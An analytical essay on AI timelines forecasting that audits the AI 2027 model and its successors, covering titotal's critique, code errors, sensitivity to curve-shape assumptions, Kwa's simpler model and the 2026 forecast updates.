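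Lifland put more weight on the other method, which starts with RE-Bench, METR's set of research engineering tasks. The forecasters estimate when an AI will match the best human on it, then add the time needed to close seven gaps between those tidy tasks and real work, such as handling large codebases or working without automatic feedback. The estimate for the first gap uses the time-horizon trend, and the other six estimates are mostly judgement. Lifland's median estimates for those six gaps total about 25 months at the 2024 pace of progress, Jurkovic's total about 17, and those of professional forecasters from FutureSearch total about 62.

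With Lifland's inputs, the time-horizon method gave a median of August 2027 and the gaps method gave December 2028. Both of Jurkovic's medians were in 2027, while the FutureSearch forecasters, who used only the gaps method, got 2032. The ranges were wide, with Lifland's 80% interval for the gaps method running from December 2025 to beyond 2050.

### A curve that reaches infinity on a fixed date

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a long audit of the model, focusing on the time-horizon method. The model's write-up contained almost no equations, so he had to reconstruct the superexponential curve from the description and the code.

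Call the first doubling time T₀ and the fraction by which each doubling shortens α. The doublings take T₀, T₀(1 − α), T₀(1 − α)² and so on, so the time needed for n of them is the sum of a geometric series:

t = T₀ × (1 − (1 − α)ⁿ) / α.

Solving for n gives n = ln(1 − αt/T₀) / ln(1 − α). Since n doublings multiply the starting horizon H₀ by 2ⁿ, the horizon at time t is

H(t) = H₀ × (1 − αt/T₀)^(ln 2 / ln(1 − α)).

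The exponent is negative, about −6.6 when α is 10%. As t approaches T₀/α, the bracket shrinks to zero and the horizon goes to infinity. With the published inputs, this happens after 4.5/0.1 = 45 months, around the start of 2029. H₀ does not affect that date. For most later dates, the formula gives complex numbers.

The next table shows how much α affects the number of months from the start of the simulation until the horizon reaches each level, without counting any help from AI with research.

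| Each doubling shorter by (α) | Jurkovic's threshold (1.5 months of work) | Lifland's threshold (10 years of work) | Infinite horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (exponential) | 45 | 73 | never |
| 5% | 36 | 51 | 90 |
| 10% (published) | 29 | 37 | 45 |
| 20% | 20 | 22 | 22.5 |

Lifland's threshold is 80 times Jurkovic's. This difference moves the date by 28 months under exponential growth, but by less than eight months under the 10% rule. Raising the threshold to 1,200 years, the top of Lifland's range, adds only four more months under that rule. The large uncertainty about what a superhuman coder requires therefore has almost no effect on the date when the 10% rule is used.

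The original simulation drew the doubling time and the threshold at random but fixed α at 10% in every superexponential run. A range this narrow fails Leamer's test, since nobody had evidence that α was exactly 10%. Lifland gave α a distribution in an update dated May 2025, and he estimated that this moved the median by only about a month. α may still matter, because spreading an input out on both sides of its old value can widen the range of results a great deal without moving the median.

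### Starting from 15 nanoseconds

A Reddit user reran the simulation with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, which describes an AI that can do nothing useful. The most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035. The lower start adds 36 doublings. At a constant 4.5 months each, these would take more than 13 years, but if each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, as in the model, they delay a ten-year horizon by only eight months. A curve that behaves this way needs strong evidence, titotal argued, and he found very little.

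*Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, the forecasters' full answer from December 2025, argues that the test changes one input that shouldn't change alone. It says the speed of doubling depends on how capable AI already is, so a 15-nanosecond AI belongs much further back on the same curve, where doublings are slow. On that view, the AI's first doubling would take about 16 years, and reaching 15 minutes would take roughly 160. This is a good answer, because the test has the usual weakness of one-at-a-time analysis. But the code did not link the two inputs, so a user who changed one had no way of knowing that the other should change too.

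The answer also assumes that each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last. The forecasters' main argument is that the horizon measures tasks by how long people take, so an AI that beats people at coding tasks of every length has an infinite horizon by definition. If such an AI is possible with a finite amount of computing power, the horizon's growth must eventually become faster than exponential. They add that long projects use the same few skills repeatedly, such as planning and noticing mistakes, so going from a 1,000-year horizon to a 2,000-year one should need less new ability than going from one minute to two.

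Against this, titotal pointed out that under the published inputs an AI's horizon would grow from 1,000 to 10,000 years of work in about five weeks. He asked what could change so much in five weeks, when the available computing power, data and staff would be nearly the same. (The simulation counts AI's own help with research separately, so that can't be the reason.)

The argument from infinite horizons supports eventual acceleration, but it doesn't establish when the acceleration starts or how strong it is. Lifland later tested his intuitions by comparing the difficulty of jumps between task lengths, without looking at what his answers implied for the curve. They implied that each doubling is about 7% easier than the one before from hours to weeks, and about 30% easier from weeks to years. By his judgement, the 10% rule was slightly too aggressive for short tasks and much too cautious for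 long ones.

### Running the model backwards

A backcast, which runs a forecasting model backwards to check it against past events, exposed a plain error. The simulation multiplies the pace of algorithmic progress by a factor that grows as AI becomes more useful to researchers. The factor starts at about 1.1 and reaches 8.5, on Lifland's estimate, when the superhuman coder arrives. When titotal ran the simulation back to 2022, the pace fell well below that of researchers with no AI help. By his calculation, the model implied that AI progress in 2025 was 66% faster than in 2022. Jurkovic himself estimated, in the same document, that chatbots and coding assistants had made algorithmic progress 3–30% faster.

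The code left out a subtraction when calculating how much AI speeds up research. Lifland meant the extra speed from AI, which is the speedup factor minus one, to grow exponentially from 0.1 to 7.5. Halfway to the superhuman coder, the extra speed would be √(0.1 × 7.5) = 0.87, for a factor of 1.87. The code instead applied the exponential growth to the whole factor, which gives √(1.1 × 8.5) = 3.06 at the same point. The code's factor also falls below one when extended back in time, which would mean AI once slowed researchers down, whereas the intended factor always stays above one. Correcting the mistake moves the median date about nine months later.

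Every forward run contained this error, but it was hard to notice there because nobody knows what the factor should be in 2028. The forecasters had separate estimates to compare the factor with only for the past.

The correction also changed which curve better fitted the history of time horizons. The exponential curve had looked decent and the superexponential one poor, but once the bug was fixed, the superexponential curve fitted much better and the exponential one missed the earliest points. The forecasters attribute the improvement largely to luck, since they hadn't run a backcast before publishing. They also give backcasts limited weight, because METR's measurements are few and noisy and the early ones come from a different set of tasks. His backcast seems to have been faulty too, because when the forecasters repeated it, the exponential curve fitted substantially better than he had shown.

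### A fitted curve and a graph from outside the simulation

Two other findings concern differences between the forecasters' published account and their code. For the gaps method, Lifland and Jurkovic fitted an S-shaped curve to past RE-Bench scores and projected that AI would match the best human in 2026. The simulation did not use this curve, but drew the date from ranges the forecasters had chosen themselves, with 80% intervals of September 2025 to January 2031 for Lifland and August 2025 to November 2026 for Jurkovic.

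The fitted curve also relied on a guess about where it would level off, which is rarely clear from the early data on an S-shaped curve. The forecasters assumed a ceiling of about 2.0, compared with 1.5 for the best human, and reported that moving it by 0.25 changed the date by only half a year. But 1.75 and 2.25 are both above 1.5. When titotal let the software choose the ceiling, it came out below 1.5, which would mean AI never matches the best human. The forecasters replied that such a low ceiling can't be right, because METR's reference solutions already score 1.0 and there is reason to think much higher scores are possible. They were right to reject that fit, but the need to overrule it also means that the data alone could not supply the date.

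At first titotal called the presentation of this curve a falsehood, partly because he had missed the table of date ranges and thought the write-up had left them out. He withdrew the word and apologized, but still thought readers would assume the fitted curve fed the simulation. The forecasters have since added a sentence saying that their dates are only partly based on it.

The graph that accompanied the scenario had a similar problem, because no run of the simulation had produced its curve. The curve reached the level of a superhuman coder in March 2027 and assumed that each doubling of the time horizon was 15% easier than the last, not 10%. The graph also omitted GPT-2 and GPT-3, the two oldest models METR had measured. Scott Alexander and Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, later plotted newly released models on versions of this graph and presented the match as support for their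 prediction, though Kokotajlo added that it was far too early to call. Lifland says he had planned to plot a real run but ran out of time.

Lifland compared the curve with simulated runs that reach a superhuman coder in March 2027, and it lay at the edge of them. The forecasters later found that the curve also contained a bug, which applied the 15% to doublings of the logarithm of the horizon instead of the horizon itself. The mistake made their case look weaker than it was, because the published curve rises faster during 2025 than a typical run. New AI models that landed on the curve were therefore ahead of the timelines model's actual forecast.

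### Six curves through the same points

METR's trend had only 11 data points at the time, and titotal's broadest objection was that so few points can't determine the shape of the curve. He fitted two accelerating curves with three adjustable numbers each, and they matched the data about equally well. One predicts an infinite horizon by 2030, and the other a horizon of a few months. He then drew six curves, each based on a plausible reason for trusting some of the data more than the rest.

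| Assumption | Reaches Jurkovic's threshold | Reaches Lifland's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% less time | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
| Jurkovic's median inputs, with the 10% rule and AI help with research | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
| The fast pace of 2024–2025 continues unchanged | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
| A gentle acceleration, fitted to all the data | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run exponential trend | 2031 | 2035 |
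| Progress levels off at a ten-hour horizon | never | never |

He endorsed none of them, and the ten-hour ceiling is arbitrary. The mid-2026 dates have since passed without a superhuman coder, and in August 2026 the AI Futures Project still placed full automation of coding in the future. The original 11 points do not rule out the other four curves. The forecasters liked this part of the critique and said it would have suited their own blog.

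### What the forecasters changed and what they defended

The AI Futures Project had offered a bounty for criticism, and it paid $500 each to titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson. Lifland and Kokotajlo first responded in a June 2025 comment that titotal's points weren't strong enough to overturn their core conclusion or move their median significantly. They later edited the comment to say that the median might move significantly.

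By December, the corrections had moved the time-horizon method's date on Lifland's inputs by 27 months, from August 2027 to November 2029, and lowered the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%. Correcting the missing subtraction that titotal's backcast exposed changed the date by nine months. The largest change in the May update, which Johnson had prompted, was a structural one that allowed properly for diminishing returns to research and added 13 months. The group has since replaced the model with the *AI Futures Model* (2025), which puts full coding automation about three to five years later than the old model did.

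The forecasters' core conclusion is that a superhuman coder by 2027 is a serious possibility. By that definition the conclusion still holds, since a 30% chance is serious. The median date, the most precise output, did not hold up, although the new median lies well inside the original 80% interval of October 2025 to 2039.

The two sides also disagree about what such a model is for. Most of all, titotal objects to people basing life decisions on it, and he recommends plans that would hold up under extreme uncertainty. Lifland answers that nobody can avoid taking a position. For example, someone who decides whether to go to law school without considering AI implicitly assumes that advanced AI is far away, because the degree costs a lot at the start and pays off over decades. *The practical value of flawed models* makes a related point, that extreme uncertainty itself implies a real chance of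 human-level AI within our lifetimes, and that most people are doing almost nothing about it. This is a fair reply to anyone who treats the audit as a reason to relax. But if uncertainty is enough to justify some preparation, the case for preparing doesn't need the model. The model adds an estimate of how likely advanced AI is in the next few years, and its errors affected that estimate.

### The scenario's pace against events

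In February 2026 the AI Futures Project graded its own predictions for 2025. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) puts overall progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace. This figure depends on the averaging method. The project averaged over categories because seven of the 15 individual predictions were about computing power. A simple mean of the 15 is 75%, and the median is 84%.

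The individual results were mixed. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, the scenario predicted that scores would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best model reached only 74.5%. Time horizons grew 1.04 times as fast as in a typical simulated run that reaches a superhuman coder in March 2027, but only 0.66 times as fast as in the mistaken graph, so anyone who judged the forecast by the graph would have wrongly concluded that progress was a third slower than the model predicted.

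In August 2026 the group raised its overall estimate to roughly 70–90% of the scenario's pace. It calculated that at 75% of that pace, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027. This milestone, the point at which an AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AIs, is slightly weaker than the superhuman coder. The August grade isn't directly comparable with February's, because the group had dropped some older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores that AI had failed to reach. The group also relies partly on judgement to estimate some of the quantities it grades, such as how much AI speeds up research.

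The group also compared the scenario's story with events. It judged the part set in early 2026, on the automation of coding, to be very accurate, and the part set in mid-2026 to be more of a miss. The story has China merging its AI projects and prioritizing the acquisition of computing power by then, and the group thought it would probably have heard if that had happened. The story's largest error concerned public attention to AI, which hadn't increased according to the survey the group had chosen to measure it. One of the forecasters later accepted that this measure perhaps didn't belong in an estimate of pace, because public attention doesn't affect how fast AI advances. Leaving it out would have pointed to earlier dates.

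Other forecasters overestimated some 2025 results and underestimated others. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey of forecasts for that year. According to the AI Futures Project, respondents expected 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025, when the actual figure was 81%, and they underestimated AI companies' revenue by a factor of about two. One respondent reported on the blog Planned Obsolescence that their own predictions were somewhat too high for benchmarks and much too low for revenue.

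### How a poorly supported model can come close

The forecasters knew the field and chose the inputs by judgement, so a good score may reflect their judgement more than the equations. Lifland's own forecast suggests this. In April 2025, before anyone had found the errors, he allowed for factors outside the model and put his median at 2030, later than either method had given him. The corrected time-horizon method later gave November 2029, so his intuition had already allowed for a delay of about the right size.

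A fairly good grade is compatible with titotal's audit, because an audit can show that a date is weakly supported but not that it is wrong. Even if a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, the missing subtraction will still have been a mistake and α a guess. Slow progress would not have proved titotal right about the curve either, since a well-supported model can also be wrong.

The record so far provides very little evidence about the curve's shape, the most disputed assumption. Nine months after a 15-minute start, exponential growth with a 4.5-month doubling time gives a horizon of 60 minutes, and the 10% rule gives 65. No benchmark is precise enough to separate them, so the good result for 2025 supports the doubling time but doesn't test the acceleration. After 36 months, in the spring of 2028, the two curves give 64 hours and about five years of work. A gap that large would be obvious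 on a benchmark with long enough tasks, but as of December 2025 the longest tasks in METR's suite took people at most 30 hours.

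## Rebuilding a timelines forecast on different assumptions

The AI Futures Project replaced the timelines model behind *AI 2027* in December 2025, and its new model predicted that the superhuman coder would arrive up to five years later. In February 2026 Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, rebuilt the new model with a quarter of its parameters and still got a date in the early 2030s. Agreement between two models is better evidence than rerunning one, but only to the extent that their structures differ, and these two have a lot in common. During 2026 the AI Futures Project also added two ways of estimating the date, and by November its forecast had returned to 2027.

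### From effective compute to an Automated Coder

The central quantity in the AI Futures Model is effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. A company with ten times the training compute, and algorithms that need a third as much compute for the same result, has thirty times the effective compute. As effective compute grows, AI can do a larger share of coding tasks. This speeds up research and leads to better algorithms, which increase effective compute further.

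The calculation has several steps. It starts by combining human and AI coding labour across many kinds of task. The tasks substitute poorly for one another, so those that AI can't yet do hold back the total. Next comes the computing power available for experiments, since faster coders help less if they have to queue for chips. Multiplying the result by research taste, the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments, gives research effort R. Software efficiency S then grows according to a standard equation from the economics of innovation:

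dS/dt = R × S^(1 − β),

where β measures how much harder improvements become to find as S rises.

The forecasters also need to know how much effective compute would let AI do all the coding, and this is the only step that uses METR's time-horizon trend. They convert the trend from calendar time into effective compute, then extend it to the horizon they think an Automated Coder needs. That horizon is a judgement: Kokotajlo initially put it at three years of human work, at 80% success, while Lifland put it at about 130 years. The gap is 5.4 doublings, which would take two and a half years at the constant 5.5-month doubling time they both used then.

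With Lifland's inputs, the model's median date for the Automated Coder was late 2030. His own forecast was mid-2032, with an 80% interval from mid-2027 to 2085, because he expected the model to contain undiscovered mistakes and thought training data might run short. With Kokotajlo's inputs, the model's median was late 2029. He kept that median but widened the range around it. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that only some of the inputs are based on data and the rest are intuitive guesses.

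### Where the five years came from

To explain the delay, the group compared the old and new models using Lifland's median inputs and the older milestone, the superhuman coder. The AI 2027 model's time-horizon method gave January 2027, and the new model gave December 2031. (With exponential growth in the old model, the starting date is September 2028 and the delay is 3.25 years.)

| Change | Approximate delay |
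|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before the milestone | 2 years |
| New parameter estimates, mostly for the time-horizon trend | 1 year |
| Slower growth in the leading company's compute and staff | 1 year |
| Experiments need compute as well as labour | 1 year |

One of the two causes of the largest delay is diminishing returns. In the old model, AI that permanently doubled the speed of research also permanently doubled the growth rate of software efficiency. Under the equation above, the growth rate doubles at first but then falls back to its old level as improvements get harder to find. Software eventually becomes 2^(1/β) times as efficient as it would have been, or four times as efficient if β is 0.5.

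The other cause is a lower estimate of how much AI helps on the way to the superhuman coder. Half of that difference comes from the missing subtraction that titotal's backcast exposed, and the rest comes from the old model's more optimistic interpolation between the present and the milestone.

About three of the five years therefore come from the model's structure, two from automation and one from experiments. Varying the old model's inputs would not have revealed the year from experiments, because none of them represented compute for experiments. New data mattered less. The time horizon at 80% success had grown more slowly than Lifland expected, which accounts for 0.6 years of the delay that came from new parameter estimates.

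The four figures add up neatly, but they are rounded and the changes interact. For instance, slower compute growth adds more time in a model where automation compensates for less of it. Introducing the changes in a different order could have given each a different share.

### The input that moves the date by two decades

In the group's sensitivity analysis, the forecast date of the Automated Coder depended heavily on three time-horizon inputs: the current doubling time, the horizon an Automated Coder needs, and how much harder or easier each doubling is than the last. The third had the largest effect, and Kwa found that it could move the date from 2028 to 2049.

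If this input is g, each doubling of the time horizon takes g times as much progress in effective compute, measured on a logarithmic scale, as the one before. Similarly, under the AI 2027 model's 10% rule, each doubling took 0.9 times as long as the one before.

Fifteen doublings separate a half-hour task from about eight years of work. If the first doubling requires an amount of progress d, all fifteen require 15d when g is 1, 10.7d when g is 0.95, and 7.9d when g is 0.9. The effect of g on calendar time is even larger, because the forecasters expect growth in compute and staff to slow, and some of the extra progress that a high g requires would fall in those slower years.

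How far g moves the date depends on the other inputs. The 2049 date comes from setting g to 1, which makes the horizon grow exponentially with effective compute. When Kokotajlo made the same change with his own inputs, his forecast for the Automated Coder moved five years later, to 2034. Also shortening the doubling time to about four months moved it earlier again, to 2030. Varying one input at a time would not have shown that the two changes nearly cancel.

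Recent data can't settle the value of g. Time horizons have grown faster since 2024, as they would if g were below 1. But around the same time, AI companies began to scale up reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results, and this could also explain the faster growth. Kokotajlo leaned towards this second explanation in December, partly because progress on other benchmarks had sped up too. He expected the boost to fade once reinforcement learning used most of the training compute. If he is right, a forecaster who treats the faster growth as evidence for a low g will extrapolate a temporary boost.

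The measurements are also getting less precise. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, released in early 2026, had a time horizon of about 12 hours at 50% success, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. That interval spans 3.6 doublings, or more than 14 months of progress at four months per doubling. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the tasks had become nearly too easy to tell the best models apart.

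The horizon also depends on the kind of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that it is about 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check than on METR's suite, and two or three times shorter on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds a much larger gap for internal work. At 80% success, horizons extrapolated from METR's data were 33 times longer than those OpenAI reported for its own work and 41 times longer than Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 20 months at the fast pace. Naam compares the company data with extrapolations, not direct measurements, so some of the gap may come from the extrapolation. Even so, a threshold of "one year of work" is unclear unless the forecaster specifies the kind of work.

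### Eight parameters instead of thirty-three

Kwa thought that time horizon was too poorly defined to pin down g, and he built a model without it. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* describes the result, which took about 15 hours to construct and write up. It has two equations:

dS/dt = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

f = σ(v × [ln(C × S) − ln E])

Here S is again software efficiency, L is the number of human researchers, C is compute, and f is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. E is the effective compute at which f reaches half. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1, and v sets how steeply f rises along it.

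The term L/(1 − f) comes from Amdahl's law, under which the parts of a computer program that nobody has sped up limit the speed of the whole. Kwa assumes a task takes no time once AI automates it, so humans concentrate on the remaining tasks. Automating half the tasks doubles the effective number of humans, and automating 99% multiplies it by 100. Kwa made three assumptions deliberately conservative: AI never automates 100% of tasks, tasks can't substitute for one another, and time horizons don't grow superexponentially.

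He took the inputs from other models and from asking around, and calls them "basically educated guesses".

| Input | Value or range |
|---|---|
| Growth in software efficiency, January 2026 | 5x a year |
| Share of research tasks automated, January 2026 | 25–50% |
| Slowness of automation, 1/v | 1.5–4.2 |
| Increasing difficulty of software progress, β | 0.3–1 |
| Combined returns to labour and compute, α + ζ | 0.8–1 |
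| Labour's part of those returns, α/(α + ζ) | 0.12–0.35 |
| Human researchers, L | Double every year until 2029, then grow 10% a year |
| Compute, C | 2.6x a year until 2029, then growth slows from 2x in 2030 to 1.25x in 2058 |

Kwa sampled the uncertain inputs independently and got a median date for 99% automation in the second half of 2032 (he gives late 2032 in his summary and mid-2032 in his discussion). He then fixed one input at a time while still sampling the rest, which is better than holding the rest at their central values. β and 1/v mattered most, and high values of either delay the date. The other inputs had modest effects.

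The first rule of sensitivity auditing is to check whether a simpler calculation would give the same answer, and here one comes close. At the middle of the ranges, 37.5% of tasks are automated in January 2026 and 1/v is 2.85, so effective compute has to grow about two-million-fold for 99% of tasks to be automated. If software efficiency keeps growing 5x a year and compute 2.6x, effective compute grows 13x a year until 2029. If compute then grows 2x a year, effective compute reaches the target around the start of 2032, less than a year before Kwa's median.

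This shortcut ignores both the help from automation and the increasing difficulty of research, which largely offset each other near the middle of the ranges. It fails when automation is slow. For example, when 1/v is 3.6, the shortcut gives 2033 but Kwa's simulation gives about 2036. The simulation therefore mainly affects the later part of the forecast.

The feedback from automation is also weak in this model. The ranges in the table imply an α of roughly 0.1 to 0.35, so 100 times as much effective labour produces only 1.6 to 5 times as much research output when compute stays the same. Most of the growth in output comes from compute, which Kwa supplies as an assumption.

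The simulation supports a central estimate in the early 2030s, but not his stronger conclusion that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it. His own range for 1/v extends past 3.6, the value at which the median reaches 2036, and his colleague David Rein would raise the bottom of the range from 1.5 to 2.1.

Kwa wanted to test the model on data from before 2026 but thought this probably wasn't feasible, because AI automated very little research before 2025. A rough check on 1/v is possible for 2025, but it isn't very informative because nobody measured well enough what share of research tasks AI could do at the start of that year. If the share rose from 20% to 37.5% over the year while effective compute grew 13x, then 1/v was 2.9, close to the middle of Kwa's range. If the share started at 30%, 1/v was 7.6,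 far outside that range.

### What the two models share

Kwa's result shows that the early-2030s date doesn't depend on time horizons, on separate treatment of research taste, or on most of the AI Futures Model's 33 parameters. This is useful because critics had focused on time horizons. But Kwa kept the core of the AI Futures Model. In both models, a single number, effective compute, determines what AI can do, the share of tasks AI can do follows the same kind of S-shaped curve, and software progress follows the same equation. Kwa also chose his compute series to approximate the AI Futures Model's after 2030.

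Neither model includes a shortage of training data, a government that slows AI down, or the effects of AI on the wider economy. If research needs some ability that doesn't improve with effective compute, both dates are too early. They could instead be too late if AI companies find a way to do research with far less compute.

The milestones differ too. An Automated Coder replaces a company's programmers, while Kwa's 99% covers all the tasks in AI research, including choosing experiments. Forecasts of different events can share a date by coincidence, so the match is weaker evidence than it first appears.

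Forecasts built with other methods also tend to fall in this period. The AI Futures Project reviewed several of them, most of which forecast artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do almost everything. The economic model GATE, from the research group Epoch AI, gives 2034. The Full Takeoff Model, which Tom Davidson built around estimates of the human brain's computing power, originally gave 2040. Updating its inputs for faster growth in compute and algorithms moved the date to the late 2020s or early 2030s. If AI companies' revenue keeps growing 4.1x a year from $20 billion, it reaches $100 trillion, roughly the size of the world economy, around the end of 2031. These methods share less of their structure with the AI Futures Model, but they all extrapolate the AI industry's recent rapid growth.

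### Replacing time horizons with coding uplift

The AI Futures Project eventually came to share Kwa's doubts about time horizons. In April 2026 it still relied on time horizons, and its forecasts moved earlier mainly because those horizons had been growing fast. The *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also cut the horizon an Automated Coder needs from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At four months per doubling, that change alone moves his forecast about six months earlier.

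Opus 4.6 affected Kokotajlo's forecast in two ways. Its measured time horizon supported a faster trend, and he lowered the threshold because the model impressed him. Using the model both ways is legitimate if it was more useful than its time horizon suggested, since that is separate information, but if the same good performance lay behind both judgements, he counted it twice.

In August the group added two alternative "anchors", the term *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) uses for ways of setting the effective compute that an Automated Coder requires. One is the leading AI company's revenue. The forecasters fit a curve relating revenue to AI capability, then guess how much revenue the company would have when it reaches the milestone. The other, which they prefer, is coding uplift, the factor by which AI help speeds up software engineers.

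They also offer a simple version of the uplift method that needs no simulation. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so the quantity that grows exponentially is the uplift minus one. If the uplift is U₀ now and U₁ at the milestone, and the uplift minus one doubles every d months, the wait is

t = d × log₂[(U₁ − 1) / (U₀ − 1)].

Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2x in August 2026, a threshold of 20x and a doubling time of five months. The time to reach the threshold is then 5 × log₂ 19, or about 21 months. The table shows how this time changes when the inputs are varied one at a time.

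| Change to Kokotajlo's inputs | Wait in months | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | May 2028 |
| Threshold of 32x | 25 | September 2028 |
| Present uplift of 1.04x | 44 | Spring 2030 |
| Present uplift of 4x | 13 | September 2027 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | 18 | February 2028 |

The 32x threshold is the full model's median. One of the two alternative values for present uplift comes from the low end of a METR study, which METR thought was biased downward. The other comes from a survey of Anthropic's staff.

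The threshold matters little because the number of doublings needed to reach it grows only logarithmically. Raising it from 20x to 32x, a 60% increase, adds only 17% to the wait. The present uplift matters more when it is close to one. At 1.04x, the uplift minus one is 0.04, compared with 1 at 2x, and closing that 25-fold gap takes another 4.6 doublings. The doubling time multiplies the logarithm, so any percentage error in it produces the same percentage error in the wait.

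The advantage of using uplift instead of time horizons is that fewer doublings remain, which leaves less room for disagreement about the curve. The logarithm isn't the advantage, because an exponential extrapolation of time horizons contains the same one. Going from 2x to 20x takes 4.2 doublings, while going from a one-hour horizon to a year of work takes 11. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, the uplift forecast moves three months earlier, while a time-horizon forecast that starts with a four-month doubling moves more than 16 months earlier.

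In exchange, the forecasters rely on a quantity that is harder to measure. Anthropic's staff reported an uplift of 1.25x in one survey and 4x seven months later, so the uplift minus one rose from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. If the first answer had been 1.5x, the doubling time would have been 2.7 months. The forecasters raised the survey-based doubling time to about 3.5 months because one Anthropic model was ahead of the company's usual trend. Kokotajlo then used five months, partly out of deference to colleagues who thought growth was slower.

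### Three anchors and one forecaster

With Kokotajlo's inputs, all three anchors gave similar dates for the Automated Coder. He was struck by this and became somewhat more confident. He stressed that he had guessed the inputs without working out the results first. Lifland and colleagues call the agreement a "somewhat encouraging sign" but remain very uncertain.

How encouraging it is depends on whether the anchors could have been wrong in different ways. Suppose three estimates have equally large errors, with standard deviation s, and the correlation between any two of the errors is ρ. The standard deviation of the error in their average is

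s × √[(1 + 2ρ) / 3].

If the errors are independent, averaging reduces the uncertainty by 42%. If the correlation is 0.8, it reduces the uncertainty by only 7%.

The three anchors use partly independent data. A flaw in METR's tasks doesn't change Anthropic's revenue, and staff who exaggerate their productivity don't affect METR's measurements. But the three forecasts share most of their other parts. Each anchor sets only the effective compute that the milestone requires, and the same simulation, with the same growth in compute and staff, then determines when AI reaches that level. An error in that simulation would move all three dates in the same direction.

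The same person also chose the inputs for every anchor. Someone who feels that automated coding is about two years away may pick a high present uplift, a modest revenue threshold and a short required horizon without calculating anything. A better test would have a different forecaster choose the inputs for each anchor without seeing the others' answers.

The three forecasters' results differed widely, although they all worked with the same model. In August, Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder was November 2027, Brendan Halstead's was January 2029, and Lifland's was January 2030. The upper ends of their 80% intervals were even further apart, at April 2030 for Kokotajlo, January 2050 for Halstead and October 2070 for Lifland.

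Kokotajlo also cited a fourth line of evidence, the mid-2027 date that follows from the pace of progress relative to the *AI 2027* scenario. If progress were running at 60% of the scenario's pace instead of 75%, the date would move to early 2028. This comparison checks whether the near term has gone as expected, but it relies on the scenario, which Kokotajlo co-wrote, for everything that hasn't happened yet.

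### The return to 2027

The latest forecasts, from November 2026, use a later milestone called the Superhuman AI Researcher. At this milestone, a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI researchers.

| Forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025, Automated Coder | Late 2029 | 2032 |
| April 2026, Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026, Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
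| November 2026, Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027 | Likely in 2027 |

Lifland's forecast for the Automated Coder must have moved by at least two years in three months, since the AI Futures Model places that milestone before the Superhuman AI Researcher. The main cause was a report in which METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that about 80% of the acceleration was due to AI. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) converts this into a 1.7x speedup from AI alone. Even with Kokotajlo's inputs, the August model had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November.

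The group first filtered the model's runs. It kept the August inputs but used only the simulated runs that matched the 1.7x speedup in November, and in those runs the median date for the Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. The date was later when the runs also had to match a 1.2x speedup in May, because the two figures together imply that AI's contribution grew more slowly than it typically does in runs that match only the November figure. The group's simpler extrapolations ranged from July 2027 to mid-2028.

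Filtering is the right way to learn from new data if the model's structure is sound. But an observation this unlikely is also evidence that the structure is wrong, and all the runs left after filtering use that structure. The group acknowledges this problem and is looking for what the model got wrong, but hasn't yet reached strong conclusions.

Critics mostly dispute the 1.7x figure. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that Anthropic probably also increased its compute for experiments faster than usual, since doing so makes sense when researchers become more productive. Tadepalli expects this to explain roughly as much of the acceleration as AI help does. If the two contributed equally to a doubling of the pace, each would account for about 1.4x.

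Tadepalli also doubts the staff's reports of their own uplift, which reached 12x in October. Even a 7x speedup would imply that Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best AI models. When OpenAI asked its researchers about a similar trade, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep using frontier AI instead of an older model. Tadepalli calculates that this implies a speedup of about 1.3x. The comparison isn't exact, because OpenAI asked about going back to an older model, not about having no AI at all.

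*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread that began in 2024, offers a different explanation. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length. Coding agents were then too weak to be the cause. Anthropic's progress sped up by a similar factor about a year later, and this may have been the same benefit from reasoning training, in which case the acceleration is a one-time change and won't compound.

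The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts the direction of the group's change but not its size. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and thinks many people are reacting late to evidence they already had.

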